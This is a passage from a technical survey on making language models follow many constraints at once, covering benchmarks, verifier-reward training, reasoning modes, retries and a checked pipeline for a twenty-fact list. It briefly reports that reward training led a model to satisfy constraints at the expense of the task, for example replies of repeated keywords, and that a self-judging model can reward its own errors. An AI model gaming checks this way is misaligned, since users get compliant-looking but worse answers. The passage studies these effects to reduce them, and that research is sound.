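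The table below shows how the main suites relate to the four ferry requirements.

| Suite | Exact count | Required format | One fact per item | Agreement with a supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | bullet points | JSON, marked titles | no | no |
| IFBench | table rows, numbers | CSV, fixed templates | no | copying tasks only |
| FollowBench | some prompts | tables and others | no | extraction and summary tasks |
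| Constraint Saturation Evaluation | words, sentences, list items | JSON, tables, lists | no | puzzles only |
| IFHierBench | list items | nested JSON, Markdown | no | no |
| LIFT-Bench | emoji and others | headings, tables, lists | no | no |

None of the six suites tests all four requirements together, and none tests for one fact per item. IFEval also doesn't score XML-style tags, although Zhou and colleagues mention them as an easy addition. IFHierBench comes close in format, and some of its prompts include a source text, but its programs don't check whether the reply contradicts that text.

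A suite for the ferry request could combine existing parts: a set of descriptions that clearly contain more facts than the prompts ask for, programs to check the count and tags, and a model judge for the other two requirements. The judge would be the least reliable part because it would have to answer 40 questions per list, two for each of the twenty items. If it wrongly rejected 1% of good items on each question, independently, it would fail about a third of perfect lists.

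## Reducing the failures through training, reasoning and repair

Besides scoring a model, verifiers can provide a reward during training and trigger a retry or a repair when an output fails a check during use.

### Verifiers as the reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kinds of reply that earn a high reward. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, used it to teach small open models to follow verifiable constraints:

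1. They took prompts from a public training set and attached one or more constraints to each, using a list of known conflicts to avoid impossible combinations.
2. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt.
3. Programs checked every constraint in every reply. The reward was a weighted sum of the checks that passed.
4. A training algorithm called GRPO compared the replies to the same prompt and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely.

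GRPO gives each reply an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of its group. If reply i has reward r<sub>i</sub> in a group of G replies, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

For each prompt, the model's weights move in the direction that increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

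Ren, He and colleagues (2026) give this form in *SEIF*. ρ<sub>i</sub> is the probability of reply i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. A positive advantage pushes this ratio up and a negative one pushes it down. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing the ratio, and the last term penalises drifting too far from a reference model.

This procedure never shows the model a correct reply, so the model has to produce some itself. *VerIF* (2025) tested whether two older open models could do this on IFEval. Their success rate was more than 20% higher when they had 64 attempts and needed only one correct reply than when they had a single attempt. Training can make these occasional correct replies more frequent.

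### Better compliance, worse answers

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 is a test of general answer quality that uses a model judge.

| Test | Before training | Verifier reward | Verifier and quality rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

This training produced large gains on IFEval and IFBench, but the gains vary by type of constraint, and exact counts are among those it improved least. On IFBench, the score for counting constraints rose only from 45 to 53, while the score for format constraints rose from 35 to 64.

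The fall in the AlpacaEval 2 score suggests that the model learned to satisfy constraints at the expense of the task, as in the flower-shop reply that consisted of repeated keywords. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade replies to IFEval and IFBench prompts after removing the constraints from the prompts, and it gave higher scores to the model from before training. That comparison is less convincing, because a recipe that never repeats a word will look strange to a judge that hasn't been shown the rule. The trained model may therefore have lost some points for doing what the user asked.

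Their remedy, shown in the last column, adds a score from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If V is the reward from the verifiers and S is the quality score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the average quality score. This reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but it kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The run also used 8 replies per prompt instead of 16, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

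### Learning from failed attempts

With many constraints, a group may contain no perfect reply. Here is an invented group of four ferry lists:

| List | Exactly 20 items | Tags closed | One fact per item | No contradiction | Share met | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | pass | pass | pass | 0.75 | +1 |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.75 | +1 |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail | fail | 0.50 | −1 |
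| 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | 0.50 | −1 |

If only perfect lists earned a reward, all four would get zero and the model would learn nothing. Rewarding the share of constraints met gives the model a training signal, but that signal is misleading about item count. It makes list 1 more likely even though it has the wrong number of items, and makes list 3 less likely even though it has the right number.

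Zhang and colleagues keep the all-or-nothing reward but change the prompt. For each prompt, their method samples six replies and selects two that failed. It then deletes the constraints that each selected reply broke and counts the reply as a success for the shortened prompt. List 1 would become a correct answer to a request for tagged, atomic, consistent facts with no required number. It would still earn zero under the original prompt, and because the two prompts differ only in the required number, the difference in reward would be due to the count alone.

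The method chooses which failures to replay by scoring each response on the model's uncertainty while writing it plus a weighted share of the constraints it met. The weight grows during training, so the method favours variety in early replays and near misses in later ones.

The table gives the share of IFBench prompts on which a model met every constraint.

| Model | Before | All-pass reward | Per-constraint reward | Replay |
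|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8% | 25.3% | 26.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.2% | 31.1% | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.9% | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.5% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from replaying failures at all rather than from choosing them carefully. Averaged over the study's seven benchmarks, replaying randomly chosen failures achieved 51% to 71% of the full method's gain over the per-constraint reward.

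Scores on three tests of mathematics and knowledge rose or fell by less than 3 points. Those tests wouldn't reveal the kind of loss Pyatkin and colleagues found, because a model can keep its mathematical ability and still write worse answers.

*SEIF* changes the training prompts instead. One copy of the model, the Instructor, adds constraints to simple requests and earns a reward when a second copy fails to meet them. The second copy then trains on these harder requests. After three rounds, Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score rose from 73.9 to 78.6, compared with 75.9 when the difficulty stayed fixed.

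The judge in *SEIF* is also a copy of the model in training, which keeps costs down but risks rewarding the model's own mistakes. A model that counts "Ines Tolland led the inquiry, which blamed a drifting buoy" as one fact would reward itself for writing it. *SEIF* still improved results on outside benchmarks, so such mistakes didn't cancel the benefit, but a pipeline that depends on one fact per item would need a separate check.

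### What built-in thinking helps and harms

Some models let the user turn off the reasoning they write before answering. Senthil Kumar's *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (June 2026) compared the two modes on IFEval using five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. For every model, reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which all instructions were followed, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. But it changed the result on 10 to 20% of prompts, turning some failures into passes and slightly more passes into failures.

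The effect depended on the type of constraint:

| Effect of thinking | Constraint types |
|---|---|
| Helped | Number of words, frequency of a letter, number of highlighted sections, number of placeholders, paragraphs with a given first word |
| Harmed | Quotation marks around the reply, exact closing phrase, separator between two answers, postscript marker, repeating the prompt first, no commas, all capitals, all lower case, reply language |
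| No stable effect | Number of bullets, sentences or paragraphs, JSON format, required or forbidden words, and others |

Thinking raised the Qwen3 models' pass rates by 5.3 points on the first group of constraints and lowered them by 8.5 on the second. Senthil Kumar had sorted the constraints partly by how thinking affected these same models, so their results were bound to differ between the groups. Four Hunyuan models that were not used in the sorting provided a better test. Thinking raised their pass rates by 11 to 20 points on the first group and lowered them by 5 to 10 on the second.

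The constraints that reasoning helps with depend on the whole reply. For example, a model that has to write 300 words can plan how long each part should be. The constraints that reasoning harms mostly require a particular piece of text to be exactly right, so a single extra comma or a friendly remark after the required ending is enough to break them.

Thinking did some of its harm by making the final answers longer on average, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison may overstate the role of length because it leaves out the pairs in which thinking changed the answer most.

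The models often wrote about the rule in their reasoning and then broke it, so forgetting the rule doesn't seem to be the main cause. The reasoning behind failed answers in the harmed group scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of relevance than the reasoning behind successful ones.

Another experiment examined how the models processed the prompt, before any reasoning. Senthil Kumar copied internal activations from the mode that passed into the mode that failed. Of the failures that thinking had caused in the harmed group, 52% were repaired by at least one such change, compared with 31% of the failures that thinking had prevented in the helped group. This suggests that turning thinking on can affect exact formatting before the model writes anything, while the benefits for planning depend more on the reasoning itself. But Senthil Kumar tried dozens of changes per reply, and some replies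 may have been so close to passing that almost any disturbance would have fixed them.

Thinking could help a model select and divide the facts for the ferry list, but it has no stable effect on bullet counts, which is a reason not to rely on it for the number of items. A program or constrained decoding can then handle the tags.

### Planning, revising and trying again

Vasileva tested three ways to help a model that already struggles with many constraints, each on three models.

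One prompt told the model to plan before writing, while a control prompt of the same length did not. At eight constraints, the fitted per-constraint pass rate was 64% with either prompt. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse when told to plan, as its all-pass rate fell below 50% at seven constraints instead of eight. The models tested often reason without being told to, so the instruction may have added little.

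Self-correction, in which the model checks and revises its own reply, raised the all-pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. Ren and colleagues also found no benefit when Qwen2.5 7B criticised and refined its own replies. Its IFEval score was 73.4 with this step and 73.9 without it. A model may overlook the same errors when checking its reply as it did when writing it.

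Each model answered every prompt five times, and a prompt counted as passed if any one answer met every constraint. The table shows each model's largest gain in the all-pass rate, next to the gain expected if the attempts had been independent.

| Model | Actual gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 points | 53 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 22 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 | 51 |

Where self-correction and retries helped, they typically let a model handle one or two more constraints before its all-pass rate fell below 50%.

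The expected gains come from a simple formula. If each attempt independently passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With p = 0.3 and five attempts, this gives 83%, a gain of 53 points. But the gain is smaller if the pass rate varies between prompts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing on half of the prompts and no chance on the rest. Its average pass rate is still 30%, but five attempts raise it only to about 49%. This gain of about 20 points is nearly two-fifths of the predicted gain, because further attempts don't help with the prompts the model can't do.

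The five answers to a prompt almost always differed in wording, but the models kept failing the same prompts. After one or two failures, changing the request therefore makes more sense than sending it again.

This is compatible with the weak correlations Vasileva found between constraints. Those correlations measure whether two constraints tend to fail in the same reply, while whether a retry helps depends on whether the same prompt fails again.

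### Retries and hidden errors

A retry can include the reason for the failure. Verma's tests did this, with up to three retries per step, and the retries produced a valid reply in 679 of the 704 cases where the first attempt failed.

It worked less well for Claude Haiku 4.5, which put a code fence around all 475 of its first attempts and so received only parsing errors. On the second attempt, 240 replies were valid and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, no reply had a fence, and every remaining failure was a text over a length limit.

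In 24 cases, Haiku failed on all four attempts. Within each case, the same field was too long in every reply. Haiku received 72 error messages, three per case, and 47 of them mentioned only the invalid JSON. In 23 of the cases, only the third message, sent before the last attempt, mentioned the length limit.

Across all models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages reported only a parsing error even though the JSON inside the code fence also broke the schema. Verma recommends removing the fence before validation so that the message includes the schema error, but didn't test this, and the existing data don't prove that it would help. Most steps that received one of these incomplete messages still succeeded eventually. GPT-4o mini also failed one step even though every error message included the exact pattern it had to match, so an accurate message isn't always enough.

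The data show that poor messages can lead to extra attempts. Haiku needed an average of 9.4 attempts per completed run, including attempts in runs that failed, when a perfect run takes three. For the ferry list, "invalid list" would be a poor message. A useful one would be "Item 3 states two facts. Item 19 gives 2021 for the new buoy, but the description gives 2020. The list has 19 items and needs 20."

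### A pipeline for the ferry list

A pipeline can reduce how much the model has to get right at once:

1. **List the facts in batches.** The program sends the whole description four times and asks for five facts each time, first about the accident, then the rescue, the inquiry, and the ship and its operator. The model writes one fact per line, without tags. Each part should contain more than five facts, so the model doesn't have to pad.
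2. **Count and tag.** The program discards extra lines, asks for any that are missing, and puts each line in a `<fact>` tag.
3. **Check each item.** A model judge answers two separate questions: does the item state exactly one fact, and does the description support it?
4. **Replace rejected items.** The program asks for a different fact about the same part of the description. It includes the rejected item, the reason and the facts already accepted, then checks the new item in the same way.

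With these steps, the sample reply couldn't be missing its closing tag, and the program would detect that the twentieth item was missing. The first question should catch the Tolland item, and the second should catch the wrong year. Because the second question requires support, it also covers invented facts that don't contradict anything.

In step 4, the model replaces a fact it can't state correctly with a different one. This works because the user wants any twenty facts. It wouldn't work if the request required specific facts.

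### Expected success and number of calls

The following estimate uses invented rates:

- 5% of items have one fault, either a second fact or a claim that the description doesn't support. The rate is the same for long and short lists.
- A single long request returns exactly twenty items 90% of the time and correct tags 98% of the time.
- Each of the judge's two questions catches 90% of the faults it is meant to find and wrongly rejects 1% of items without that fault.
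- All these errors are independent.

With one long request and no checks, the chance of a correct list is

$$0.90 \times 0.98 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 32\%$$

In the pipeline, a sound item passes both questions with a probability of 0.99² = 0.980. A faulty item passes if one question misses the fault and the other raises no false alarm, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099. The share of all items that pass is therefore

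$$0.95 \times 0.980 + 0.05 \times 0.099 \approx 0.936$$

About 0.53% of the accepted items are still faulty, so the chance that all twenty are sound is 0.9947<sup>20</sup>, or about 90%.

The pipeline checks about 21.4 items on average to get twenty accepted ones. That takes about 48 calls, of which 4 are for the batches, 43 for the checks and 1 or 2 for replacements. The table compares this with sending the long request repeatedly until a whole list passes every check.

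| Method | Average calls | Final lists that are fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| One long request, no checks | 1 | 32% |
| Repeat the long request until a list passes | 154 | 90% |
| Check each item and replace rejected ones | 48 | 90% |

Repeating the whole request is wasteful because one rejected item means discarding the other nineteen. Stopping at the first rejected item would reduce the 154 calls to about 90. This calculation assumes independent attempts, but Vasileva's results suggest that repeating the same request would work less well than the calculation predicts.

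The pipeline is less sensitive to this assumption. If 30% of replacement items were faulty instead of 5%, the success rate would fall only from 90% to 86%, because most lists need just one or two replacements.

Missed faults do much more damage than false alarms:

| Judge | Average calls | Final lists that are fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of faults, rejects 1% of sound items | 48 | 90% |
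| Catches 90% of faults, rejects 5% of sound items | 54 | 90% |
| Catches 70% of faults, rejects 1% of sound items | 47 | 73% |

The judge should be strict when the description has more facts than the list needs, because a false alarm adds about three calls, while a missed fault ends up in the final list. But it mustn't be stricter about one kind of fact than others, because a judge that rejected every item with a date would produce a correct list with no dates.

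Most of the 48 calls are short, and the question about atomicity doesn't need the description. Asking the judge about all the items in a batch or list at once could bring the total below ten, though judges tend to be less accurate when they check more items. Requesting all twenty facts at once, with the same checks and replacements, would take three fewer calls under these assumptions, so batches are more useful for lists long enough for the model to stop early or lose accuracy.

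The least certain assumption is that the judge's errors are independent of the writer's. If the same model does both jobs, it may accept the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. The risk is greater when the description contradicts well-known facts, because the judge could reject items that are false in the real world but fit the description, and accept real facts that the description rules out. Before using the pipeline, its designer should test the judge on items with known faults, including real facts that the description contradicts.
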